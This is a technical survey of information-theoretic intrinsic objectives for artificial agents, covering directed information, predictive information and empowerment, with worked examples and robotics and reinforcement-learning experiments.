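# Information-theoretic intrinsic objectives for agents and their relation to measures of integrated information

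## The agent, its surroundings and the information between them

An intrinsic objective is a score that an artificial agent can raise even when no one has given it a task. The score depends only on how the agent interacts with its surroundings. It might measure how well past sensations predict later ones, or how much the agent's actions can change what it senses next, which is called empowerment. Engineers have used such scores to build artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, often to produce exploration or coordinated movement in settings that provide no reward. Many of the scores come from information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication, which measures uncertainty in bits.

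Measures of integrated information, developed in a separate body of work, use the same few quantities to score how far the parts of a system act as a whole. Whether an agent with a strong intrinsic objective becomes more integrated as it learns depends on which variables the formulas for the objective and for integration include.

### The perception-action loop

Researchers model the traffic between an agent and its surroundings as a repeated cycle over four variables. E is the state of the environment, S the sensor reading, M the agent's internal state (its memory, or the activity of the network that controls it) and A the action. A prime marks the next time step. The cycle then unrolls into a chain:

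E → S → M → A → E′ → S′ → M′ → A′ → …

Two more arrows run from E to E′, because the world carries on whether or not the agent acts, and from M to M′, because memory persists. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, add an arrow from A to M′ so that the agent can remember what it did. That arrow matters only when the agent picks its actions partly at random, because otherwise M already determines A.

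Four mechanisms underlie the arrows, each a table of conditional probabilities. The environment changes according to p(e′|e,a), the sensors respond according to p(s|e), the memory updates according to p(m′|m,a,s′), and the agent acts according to its policy, p(a|m). Multiplying these probabilities together step by step from a starting state gives the probability of any whole history. In *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop*, Ay and Zahedi (2014) call the first two mechanisms extrinsic because they encode the agent's body and habitat, and treat only the memory update and the policy as open to learning.

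The boundary between agent and environment is slightly odd, because Biehl and colleagues count even noise inside the agent's sensors as part of the environment. Likewise, if a wheeled robot sends the command "forward" and its wheels slip, the slipping belongs to the environment because the robot has access only to the command. An agent can therefore influence its sensor readings S′ only by acting, and changing its memory affects S′ only if it leads to a different action.

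Removing arrows gives some familiar machines. Without the arrow from A to E′, the agent is a passive observer, like a weather station. Without the arrow from S to M, it is an open-loop controller, like a washing machine that runs on a timer. If M has no effect on M′, it is a reactive controller, which responds only to the present reading.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits.

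Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, learning X cuts the uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to about 0.47, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X by the same amount.

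The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) is how much information X adds about Y when Z is already known. It can be smaller or larger than the mutual information I(X;Y). If X and Y both copy the same fair coin flip Z, then I(X;Y) is 1 bit and I(X;Y|Z) is 0. If X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match, then I(X;Y) is 0 and I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], measures how far a distribution p lies from a reference distribution q. Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and a glance raises its probability that the door is locked to 90%. The divergence of its new belief from its old one is about 0.53 bits. The divergence is not symmetric, and a change from 90% back to 50% gives about 0.74 bits. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution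 of two variables from the distribution they would have if they were independent.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution can achieve. The copying channel that errs 10% of the time has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, which a sender reaches by using 0 and 1 equally often. A sender who transmits 1 nine times out of ten gets only about 0.21 bits through the same channel. For an agent, the mutual information between actions and later readings therefore depends on how often it actually takes each action, while the capacity is the maximum over all the ways it could choose its actions.

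### Directed information

Mutual information is an unreliable measure of influence when there is feedback. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin toss at every step and repeats what it saw as its next action. Its actions don't affect the coin, yet over ten steps its actions and sensor readings share 9 bits, because every action from the second onwards matches the previous toss. Someone who saw only that figure might think the agent had a good deal of control. This example is adapted from *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026), where two sequences of length n share n − 1 bits and all of the influence runs one way.

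Directed information deals with this by respecting the order of events. Hans Marko worked out the underlying idea in the 1960s as a theory of two-way communication, which he tried out on a pair of monkeys, and James Massey gave it its present form in 1990. Write Sᵢ for the reading that follows action Aᵢ, and Aⁱ for the first i actions. Then

I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Aⁱ; Sᵢ | Sⁱ⁻¹).

Each term is the information that the actions so far add about the next reading, beyond what all the earlier readings provide. For the agent that copies the coin, every term is zero because nothing predicts a fair toss. The flow from readings to actions, Σᵢ I(Sⁱ⁻¹; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹), is the full 9 bits.

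These two flows add up to the mutual information, which is Massey's conservation law. The law follows from writing the joint entropy of actions and readings as a sum over events in the order they happen (A₁, S₁, A₂, S₂ and so on), subtracting it from H(Aⁿ) + H(Sⁿ), and collecting the terms for actions and readings separately. Mutual information therefore overstates the agent's influence by the size of the feedback. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) also notes that mutual information and directed information are equal when there is no feedback.

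The feedback term also has a causal meaning. An observer can predict the readings either by watching which actions the agent chooses or by forcing the actions and seeing what changes. Tsur and colleagues show that the average divergence between the two predictions equals the flow from readings back to actions. For example, an observer can learn nine tosses from the coin copier's freely chosen actions, but none from forced actions.

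That result assumes that the two recorded sequences leave out no common cause. In the loop they generally do leave one out, because E is hidden. Ay and Zahedi examine the resulting errors using transfer entropy, a close relative of directed information that counts only influences from strictly earlier steps. A passive observer cannot affect its sensors, yet the transfer entropy from its memory to its sensors can be positive, because memory and world may share a history that the sensor record does not capture. Transfer entropy can also miss a real influence. Suppose two units, X and Y, each take at every step the reverse of Y's last value, with occasional mistakes, so Y alone drives X. As the mistakes become rarer, X's own past comes to predict X just as well as Y's past does, and the transfer entropy from Y to X falls towards zero, while a measure based on intervention rises towards 1 bit.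 A transfer entropy of zero is therefore weak evidence that one variable has no effect on another, especially in small deterministic networks.

An agent is better placed than these examples suggest when it comes to its own actions. Ay and Zahedi call p(s′|m,a), the agent's expectation of the next reading given its internal state and action, its world model. Provided that every combination of internal state, action and reading has some chance of occurring, the effect of forcing an action follows from the world model alone:

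p(s′|do(a)) = Σₘ p(m) p(s′|m,a).

This works because the action depends on the past only through M, so holding M fixed removes the confounding. The agent can estimate everything on the right-hand side from ordinary experience, without an outside experimenter.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic objectives

An extrinsic objective rewards the agent for outcomes that someone has marked as good in advance, such as clean dishes or points in a game. Intrinsic objectives, as Biehl and colleagues describe them, depend only on the dynamics of the loop between the agent and its surroundings, without assigning meanings to outcomes in advance. The same formula can therefore drive a crawling robot or a program in a grid world.

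A recent review, *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic rewards differently. It calls a reward extrinsic if it is a fixed function of state and action, and intrinsic if it depends explicitly on the agent's policy. This test captures a real difference, since a bonus for unlikely actions shrinks as those actions become habits, whereas the reward for sugar is the same however often the agent seeks it. But the test seems to misclassify empowerment, which the review lists as intrinsic. In its standard form, empowerment is a capacity, which assumes the best possible distribution of actions, so in a fixed environment with a visible state it gives each state the same value whatever the agent's policy. It is safer to define intrinsic rewards by their independence from any task.

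### Reward, by-product and measurement

An information quantity can play three roles in the study of an agent. It can be a reward, which the training procedure calculates and then raises by adjusting the policy or the memory. It can be a by-product, which rises while the designer trains the agent to do something else, such as find food. Or it can be a measurement that an observer makes from outside and that plays no part in producing the agent. Detecting a by-product requires an outside measurement, but an observer can also measure a machine that nobody trained. Ay and Zahedi explicitly separate reward from measurement, noting that researchers have used information theory both to drive learning in robots and to analyse the robots' behaviour from a scientist's point of view.

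An agent that calculates its own reward can use S, M and A but has no direct access to E, so it cannot calculate I(E;M|S), the information that its internal states carry about the environment beyond what its current sensors carry. An observer with a simulator can calculate this quantity because the simulator also gives access to E.

Evidence about one role also transfers poorly to another. Even if agents that control their surroundings well have high mutual information between actions and readings, rewarding this mutual information might not produce control, because the coin copier would get its 9 bits without controlling anything. The same caution applies when a measure of integration rises in agents that are learning something else.

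### One formula, several variables

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), a theoretical paper without experiments, shows most clearly how much the choice of variable matters. It starts from a single Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual joint distribution of an agent's inputs x and some further variable z, and a target distribution over the same pair. If the target is rich enough to link x and z, minimising the divergence increases the mutual information between them. When z stands for actions, the formula yields empowerment. When z stands for the agent's estimate of the world's state, or the parameters of its model, the formula yields representation learning if x is past input and a drive to gather information if x is future input. Perception and action both minimise this divergence, perception by changing the agent's beliefs and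 action by changing its inputs.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, point out that agent and environment are formally interchangeable, because swapping actions with observations turns each into the other. They define empowerment through the information flow from actions to observations, and plasticity through the reverse flow, the influence of what an agent observes on what it later does. Despite this symmetry, the two objectives favour different behaviour. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, compared them in a world of two states and two actions. The policy with the greatest flow from actions to states was random, with even odds in one state and odds of one to two in the other. The policy with the greatest flow from states to actions assigned one fixed action to each state. An agent optimised for plasticity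 ended with about 0.92 bits of it and 0 bits of flow from actions to states, since an action that the current state fully determines has no variation of its own to pass on. In a larger grid with one predictable room and one where every move landed the agent somewhere at random, whatever action it took, the plasticity maximiser went to the random room.

Two objectives with similar formulas can affect different things: the readings that reach the sensors, the actions the agent takes, the beliefs it holds, or the way the parts of its internal state depend on one another. Integrated information concerns the last of these. An analysis of any intrinsic objective should therefore identify which of the four it changes and whether that change affects how M is organised.

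## Predictive information: how much the past says about the future

Predictive information is the mutual information between everything observed so far and everything still to come. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define it for any data stream, without assuming a model of its source. Other researchers call the same quantity excess entropy or effective measure complexity. As an intrinsic objective, it rewards an agent for acting in ways that make its sensor readings good predictors of later ones.

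### From whole histories to one step

Write H(T) for the entropy of T consecutive readings, and suppose that the statistics of the stream do not drift over time. The information that T past readings give about the next T′ is then

H(T) + H(T′) − H(T + T′).

Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to the length of the record cancels out of the predictive information. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 10 bits of entropy and twenty have 20, so ten tosses give 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 bits of information about the next ten. Only the part that grows more slowly contributes. If a stream stays partly random, predictive information as a fraction of the data an observer collects therefore approaches zero as the record grows.

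How predictive information grows with the number of observations depends on how much there is to learn. For a repeating cycle it levels off, because an observer who knows the current position in the cycle has nothing more to learn. Bialek and colleagues show that if the data follow a rule with K unknown parameters, predictive information grows without limit, roughly as (K/2) log₂ N after N observations, as the observer keeps estimating the parameters more precisely. It can grow even faster when no finite list of parameters captures the rule.

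A robot cannot sample its whole past and future, so work in robotics mostly uses a one-step version, I(S;S′), the mutual information between one sensor reading and the next. The two versions are equal if the readings form a Markov process, meaning that the present reading contains everything in the past that helps predict the future, but robots' sensor readings rarely do.

### Variety and predictability

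The one-step version splits into two terms:

I(S;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S).

In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) call the first term diversity and the second compliance. The first is large when the agent encounters many different readings about equally often. The second is small when each reading largely determines the next, which requires the agent to act in ways that its body and surroundings make predictable.

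A sensor stuck at one value is perfectly predictable, but its reading never varies, so H(S′) = 0 and it scores 0 bits. A fair coin has H(S′) = 1 bit, but the last toss does not help predict the next, so H(S′|S) is also 1 bit and the score is again 0. A reading that repeats the values 1, 2, 3, 4 in order takes each value a quarter of the time, so H(S′) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The current value determines the next, so H(S′|S) = 0 and the score is 2 bits, the maximum for a stream with four possible values.

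An agent that maximises this quantity should therefore avoid both standing still and thrashing about at random.

### A learning rule for robots

In *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) used predictive information both to measure robot behaviour and as an objective for a robot to maximise. They studied chains of two-wheeled robots. A single neuron controlled each wheel, and the wheel's measured speed was fed back into the neuron's next command. Predictive information peaked when this feedback was just strong enough to keep a wheel turning in either direction, but weak enough for a push to reverse the wheel's direction.

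That learning rule assumed a world that responds deterministically apart from some Gaussian noise. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, dropped the assumption. Their robots are reactive, so the policy is p(a|s), and each controller keeps three tables: how often each reading has occurred, p(s); how often each reading followed a given reading and action, p(s′|s,a); and the policy itself. Together the tables give the joint distribution of successive readings,

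p(s,s′) = Σₐ p(s) p(a|s) p(s′|s,a),

which is all that I(S;S′) requires. The robot never needs access to the environment's state E.

At each step the controller updates the first two tables by counting. It then adjusts the policy along the gradient of I(S;S′), the direction in which the score rises fastest. For each action it calculates

F(s,a) = p(s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [p(s′|s) / p(s′)]

and shifts probability towards the actions whose F is above average for that reading. An action does well if it leads to readings that are more likely after s than they are in general. The adjustments shrink as 1/(n+1), where n counts the steps, so the policy eventually settles.

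The researchers tested the rule in simulation on chains of one, three and five robots, each 10 cm across, in an arena 8 metres square. In some chains each robot had one controller for both wheels, and in others each wheel had its own. The controllers sensed only wheel speed, sorted into four bins per wheel, and did not communicate with each other. Predictive information rose in all six set-ups during a million updates, or about 27.5 simulated hours.

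A chain moves only if most of its segments pull the same way, so the ground it covers is an indirect measure of coordination. Chains with a controller for every wheel did better than chains with one per robot, and the five-robot chain with ten controllers was the quickest to explore well. In the three-robot chain, each controller kept its wheel turning in the same direction with a probability of only about 0.6. But the chain reversed only if four controllers switched together, which has a probability of roughly 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, so it kept moving the same way for long stretches. Much of the coordination came from the hinges between the robots.

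More controller capacity did not guarantee a higher score. A single robot with one controller for both wheels reached 1.66 bits out of a possible 4, while separate controllers reached 1.80 out of 2 for each wheel. The researchers then built a joint policy from the two separately trained ones. Its score was about twice that of a single wheel, and another million updates hardly changed it. The joint controller could therefore represent the better solution, but its original training had stopped at a worse one.

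### The time-local version

Averaging over a long record makes little sense for a robot whose behaviour keeps changing. Ay, Bernigau and colleagues (2011) studied the dynamics of predictive information in linear systems in *Information-driven self-organization*. Maximising predictive information made the controller of a noisy oscillator sweep through the available frequencies. If the world contained a hidden oscillation, the controller came into resonance with it. But in a linear system, maximising predictive information can also amplify movements without limit, until the quantity is no longer defined.

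Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, extended the approach to nonlinear controllers and to behaviour that never settles. Their time-local predictive information is the mutual information between the latest two readings, given the specific reading observed a few steps earlier. With that earlier reading fixed and a deterministic controller, all variation within the window comes from prediction errors and how the loop transforms them.

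The method needs two small neural networks. One sets the actions, a = tanh(Cs + h), where C contains the connection strengths and h the thresholds. The other predicts the next reading from the current reading and action, and adapts quickly to reduce its errors. Chaining the two gives a map from one reading to the next. Let L be the slope of this map, the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks in one step. With a single sensor and a window of two steps, an early error ξ₁ has become Lξ₁ by the time a fresh error ξ₂ joins it. The variance of the final reading is then (1 + L²) times the variance of one error, and for small Gaussian errors the time-local predictive information is

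½ log₂(1 + L²).

It is half a bit when disturbances keep their size (L = 1), and rises as the loop amplifies them more.

With many sensors the formula becomes ½ log₂|Σ| − ½ log₂|D|, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the accumulated deviations, D is the covariance matrix of the errors from a single step, and the bars denote determinants. The learning rule drops the second term, which rewards predictability, on the assumption that the controller does not affect the size of the errors. In practice the rule pushes the robot towards sensitivity, and the movement stays predictable only if the controller is simple enough to keep it so. Martius and colleagues report that simple controllers generally do this.

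Each update to the connection strengths has two parts. The first strengthens connections that amplify disturbances. The second weakens a connection when a neuron's input and output are both large and have the same sign. This keeps the neuron out of the flat ends of the tanh curve, where it would hardly respond to its sensors.

For example, a single neuron that senses its own last output, plus noise, has two resting states when C is above 1, like a ball that can sit in either of two wells. The update makes the occupied well shallower, because disturbances fade more slowly in a shallow well. Eventually the well disappears and the ball rolls into the other one, where the process starts again. The score climbs steadily between jumps and falls at each one, while C stays around 1.2. With a very long window, the threshold would instead settle at the value that makes the wells equally deep, and the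 updates would no longer cause switching. The researchers write that "actually nothing is learnt" and prefer to call the process exploration, because the system never reaches a final behaviour.

Martius and colleagues also tried the rule on two simulated bodies. One, the Armband, is a ring-like robot with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints, and its motors are too weak to hold it in the shape of a wheel. One neuron controlled each joint and sensed only that joint's position. No fixed setting of the connection strengths and thresholds produced much movement. When the rule updated them fast enough, the robot began to roll, climbed over obstacles and turned back at walls. It stopped when the researchers switched the updates off mid-run, and resumed rolling when they switched them back on.

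The other body was a humanoid with 17 joints and one shared controller. It spent 40 simulated minutes in each of four settings (lying on flat ground, hanging from a bungee cord, gripping a high bar and stuck in a narrow pit). Each run started from the same connection strengths but in one of three poses. The strengths it developed clustered by setting, whatever the starting pose, so the controller had come to reflect its physical situation. A few components described most of the movement over short stretches, but longer stretches required more because the movement changed from one simple pattern to another.

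Martius, Jahn and colleagues ran the first test of the algorithm on a physical robot, reported in *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization*. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes studies that used the time-local version to generate a robot's behaviour around people.

### Cheap ways to a high score

Very simple behaviour can yield high predictive information. The four-step cycle reaches the maximum for its four values, and an agent that reads the hour from a clock once an hour would get log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, without influencing anything. Using the whole past and future does not distinguish cycles of the same period either, because according to *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, every process that repeats with period p has exactly log₂ p bits, whatever the pattern within the cycle.

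The robots found such shortcuts. The single robot that scored 1.80 bits per wheel did so by flicking each wheel between two neighbouring speeds, with an occasional change of direction. Its inertia made the flicker reliable. The five-robot chain with separate wheel controllers scored only 0.84 bits per controller, yet it covered the arena much sooner. Zahedi, Ay and Der accept that researchers cannot tell how behaviour has changed from a rise in the average score alone, and also have to watch the robot.

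The score also depends on how finely the researcher divides the readings, and *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015) argues that predictive information needs a stated resolution before it can measure complexity. The flickering robot reached 92% of the possible maximum with four bins per wheel, but only 41% when the researchers re-analysed its recorded speeds with thirty bins.

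Predictable parts also need not form a coordinated whole. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, simulated a lattice of magnetic spins and treated each one as an agent that senses how far it disagrees with its four neighbours and can flip. When the coupling between neighbours was strong, the spins locked together and predictive information fell almost to zero. Under one standard flipping rule, predictive information was highest as the coupling approached zero. With so little coupling, a spin flips almost every time its turn comes, and each flip reverses the sign of its reading. Each spin's readings are therefore varied and predictable, even though the lattice looks random. Under another rule, which leaves uncoupled spins to flip by chance, predictive information peaked near the critical point between order and disorder. The robot chains coordinated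 because hinges linked their parts, and the objective alone does not provide that link.

One reply to this objection is that simple cycles are a problem only for the one-step, long-run version. The time-local rule keeps destroying any pattern the robot settles into, though the Armband's path between its walls was still cyclic. Another reply appeals to the full definition, under which the predictive information from a short cycle soon stops growing, while that from an environment with a rule still to learn keeps growing. An agent that could maximise the full quantity would therefore have a reason to leave the clock. However, the robots were rewarded only for one-step or short-window versions.

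### What one step leaves out

A reading that repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 has period four, so its full predictive information is 2 bits. Its one-step score is zero, because 0 and 1 are each followed equally often by 0 and by 1. An agent that remembered the previous reading as well as the current one could predict the stream perfectly but would still score zero.

Zahedi, Ay and Der concede that the one-step value "will not come close" to the full quantity for most embodied systems, but defend it because it had worked in earlier experiments. Martius and colleagues define their objective as the one-step form. In 2025, Chen and Prokopenko wrote that researchers had so far applied predictive information maximisation only to memoryless agents, although they think it could be adapted to agents with memory.

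Calling the time-local robots "memoryless" is slightly misleading. The Armband's controller has no recurrent connections, but its connection strengths and thresholds change 25 times a second in response to recent readings, and the robot does not move without those changes. These strengths and thresholds carry the effects of past readings forward, so they belong to M in the notation of the perception-action loop. I(S;S′) does not include M, so a higher score does not show how the parts of M depend on one another. Predictive information calculated over a network's own states is a different quantity.

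### Predictability and usefulness

Bialek and colleagues give a reason to expect predictive information to be useful. Acting takes time, so sense data can guide an action only if they carry information about conditions when the action takes effect, and "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism". This shows that useful information must be predictive, but not that all predictive information is useful, as the agent in front of the clock illustrates. Supporters of the objective make the more modest claim that an agent which has explored the regularities of its body and surroundings can use them for whatever task comes along.

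Zahedi, Martius and Ay tested this by adding one-step predictive information to a task reward. Their training program nudged a neural network's parameters in opposite directions, ran a trial with each version and moved the parameters towards the better one. Each trial's score was the task reward plus a weighted bonus for predictive information, with the weight set as a percentage of the largest possible task reward. For comparison, they ran the same experiments with entropy alone as the bonus, which rewards variety whether or not it is predictable.

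The first task was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. They chose it partly because success lowers the bonus, since a balanced pole produces a nearly constant reading. The network earned a task reward only while the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. Over 100 runs per setting, a predictive information bonus with a weight of up to 5% sped up early learning. After about 4,000 of the 10,000 rounds, networks trained without a bonus had overtaken those with the 5% weight. Small weights still did no harm or helped slightly, but the gains were not significant. Using entropy alone as the bonus improved both learning speed and final performance at every weight.

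In the second experiment, a six-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground. The set-up favoured learning because the controller had a good record on similar tasks and the reward rose smoothly with distance. Calculating predictive information for all the sensors together would have taken too much computation, so the researchers summed it over 20 randomly chosen pairs of joint sensors. Neither bonus had any noticeable effect.

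In the last and much harder task, another six-legged robot, with 156 adjustable parameters and a controller not designed for walking, had to climb out of a walled trap. It received no task reward until it was outside. With a bonus weight of 1%, the average number of rounds needed to escape reliably fell from about 500 to 250 with no wall, from 1,100 to 350 with a 10 cm wall, and from 5,000 to 1,000 with a 20 cm wall. But the robots trained with a bonus ended up no better than those trained without one, and often worse. Entropy alone worked about as well as predictive information.

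The researchers therefore advise against adding one-step predictive information to a task reward in this kind of training, except for hard tasks with sparse rewards, where a quick first success matters more than eventual skill. They attribute the early gains to the variety term, which keeps the robot trying new movements until it finds the reward by chance. In the cart-pole task, the next angle is always easy to predict from the current one, so the predictability term has nothing to improve and, they suspect, only reduces exploration. In the trap, they think predictive information captured real regularities in an uncertain setting. It may have, but rewarding entropy worked as well there, so the results give no evidence that rewarding predictability helped.

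The study covers one training method and one way of combining the rewards. Evidence from artificial evolution is mixed. Zahedi, Martius and Ay cite earlier work by Prokopenko and colleagues in which a snake-like robot moved more robustly when its fitness score included predictive information as well as distance travelled. In another evolution experiment, selecting for predictive information hurt performance.

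Zahedi, Martius and Ay propose several remedies. One is to let the weight of the bonus decay over time, though they had avoided this at first because it gradually switches off the drive meant to keep learning open-ended. They also suggest multiplying the two rewards, or using the gradient of predictive information in place of random exploration. Another proposal is to replace predictive information, which measures the correlation between successive readings, with a measure of causal influence in the sensorimotor loop.

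## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can change what it senses

An agent that reads a clock every hour has high predictive information but no empowerment, because nothing it does changes the next reading. Empowerment counts only the effects of the agent's own actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of actions to a later sensor reading. For n actions from a given starting point,

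C = max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ),

where Aⁿ is the sequence, Sₙ is the reading that follows the last action, and the maximum runs over every way of assigning probabilities to the sequences.

Because of that maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do, not necessarily what it does. An agent has 0 bits of empowerment if all of its hundred actions lead to the same reading, and 1 bit if it can reliably bring about either of two readings, even if it always brings about the same one. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the remaining "empty shell". The formula therefore includes neither the policy nor the internal state M.

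An agent with empowerment as its intrinsic objective seeks states from which it could do many different things. Klyubin and his co-authors were partly inspired by board games such as Othello, where having more available moves is usually an advantage.

### A grid with five moves

Suppose an agent lives on an infinite square grid. At each step it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its exact position. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many end in the same place, so the agent can reach only 13 cells. The sequence fully determines the final position, so H(S₂|A²) = 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of that position. This entropy is largest when all 13 cells are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. Klyubin and colleagues note that, in general, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps.

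In the corner of a walled room, where moving into a wall leaves the agent in place, the agent can reach only 6 cells in two steps. Empowerment there is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so an agent that maximises it would leave the corner for the open floor.

The agent's actual influence can be lower than its empowerment, which is 3.70 bits however it chooses its moves. If it picks each move uniformly at random, its actions and final position share about 3.54 bits of information, because five of the 25 sequences lead back to the start and only one leads to each of the four farthest cells. If it always stays put, they share 0 bits.

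Noise lowers empowerment even when the agent can still reach the same cells. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a command works 80% of the time and otherwise produces one of the other four moves at random. The agent can still reach five cells in one step, but knowing the command now leaves about 1.12 bits of uncertainty about where it ends up, so one-step empowerment falls from log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, to 1.20 bits. If the commands had no effect on the odds, empowerment would be 0, although the agent's position would vary as much as before.

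### Finding the best distribution of actions

Empowerment can be calculated by counting distinguishable outcomes if there is no noise. Otherwise, the best distribution of action sequences is rarely obvious, and the standard way to find it is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with any distribution that gives every action sequence some probability, and calculates the probability p(s) of each later sensor reading. For each sequence it then calculates D(p(s|aⁿ)‖p(s)), which is large if the sequence leads to readings that are otherwise rare. It multiplies the sequence's probability by 2 to the power of this divergence, rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and repeats these steps with the new distribution, which raises the mutual information towards the capacity.

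On the two-step grid, one round is enough. The algorithm starts with 25 equally likely sequences. Only one sequence ends two cells north, and the algorithm multiplies its probability by 25. For each sequence that returns to the start, it multiplies the probability by 5. After rescaling, every reachable cell has probability 1/13.

The method can reach any desired precision, but it requires the probability of every sensor reading after every action sequence. With five possible actions at each step, there are almost 10 million ten-step sequences. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) applies the method to one-step empowerment in an agent that stores its model of the world as a table.

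For larger problems, Mohamed and Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), used a learned approximation. In the one-step case, the mutual information is H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s). The agent knows its own policy π, so it can calculate the first term. The second requires the true odds that each action led to the observed result, and a neural network q that guesses the action from the states before and after it can stand in for them. This gives a lower bound:

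I(A;S′|s) ≥ average of [log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ π(a|s)].

The agent can use the expression in brackets as a reward. If it chooses among four moves with equal odds and the network always guesses correctly, the reward is 2 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) shows that the bound falls short of the mutual information by exactly the average divergence between the true odds and the network's guesses. The bound falls further short of empowerment if the policy does not achieve the capacity.

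A low score can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that the network is poor at recognising that control. Continuous actions can instead make the score too high. Without noise, a reading could reveal an action to unlimited precision, and the mutual information would be infinite. Belikov recommends limiting the range of actions and adding noise.

### Skills in place of action sequences

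Skill-discovery methods apply the same bound to whole behaviours. Eysenbach and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DIAYN, in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). At the start of each run, the program draws a label z, and the policy chooses actions based on the current state and the label. A second network, q, predicts the label from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z), plus a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. With 16 equally likely labels, the average reward before the bonus is at most 4 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if every skill leads to recognisably different states.

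This changes the original quantity in three ways. A skill can react to what happens along the way, whereas Klyubin's agent commits to its whole action sequence at the start. DIAYN also keeps the probabilities of the skill labels fixed, so it measures the influence the agent has with its current skills, which may be less than the maximum possible. Finally, DIAYN scores a set of behaviours, usually from one starting region, while empowerment scores the state itself.

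Skills can be distinguishable without being useful. According to *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), skills learned through mutual information are not enough to represent every policy that might be optimal for some task. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a case with two skills and three actions. Each skill can earn the full DIAYN score by first taking its own labelling action, which leads to a state that identifies the skill, and then acting at random. A policy that takes the third action, READ, explores strictly better than any set of skills that maximises this score.

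*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) uses skills to estimate empowerment and then trains a separate policy to seek it. The paper defines effective empowerment as the influence of a particular set of skills, and potential empowerment as the most influence any set could achieve. One policy practises skills from many starting states, and how easily the skills can be told apart gives a lower bound on each state's potential empowerment. A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and moves the agent to starting states where the estimate is high.

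They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, build, craft tools and fight enemies. After a billion steps of training, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 possible achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of intrinsic exploration. The agents collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools, and dodged or killed zombies. Early in training they also walled themselves in with plants and tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft anything complex.

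The score alone did not guarantee such behaviour. When Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over all 42 variables of a simulated ant-like robot, one version of the method learned to detect tiny disturbances, which produced high mutual information but no meaningful movement. The researchers therefore also measured what the agents did, such as how close they came to movable objects.

### Empowerment and instability

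Robots with continuous movements allow another approximation, which also explains some of the behaviour that empowerment produces. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, assume that the agent can push its surroundings only weakly. They work out where the system would go with no pushes, and then how a small push at each moment would shift its later states. With Gaussian noise, the result is a set of parallel channels, one for each independent direction in which the system responds. Their total capacity is

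C = max ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the strength of the response in direction i, and σᵢ is the power the agent puts into it, out of a fixed budget. The best allocation, known as water-filling, serves the most responsive directions first. Suppose there are two directions with strengths 4 and 1. With a budget of 0.5, all the power goes to the stronger one and the capacity is 0.79 bits. With a budget of 1, the weaker direction gets an eighth of the power and the capacity is 1.17 bits.

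Empowerment is therefore high wherever the system amplifies small pushes. For a single push and a very long horizon, the calculation reduces to Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink, taken only in directions the agent can push. The time-local predictive information of a one-sensor robot, ½ log₂(1 + L²), has the same form, but involves the robot's loop amplifying prediction errors rather than the system amplifying the agent's actions.

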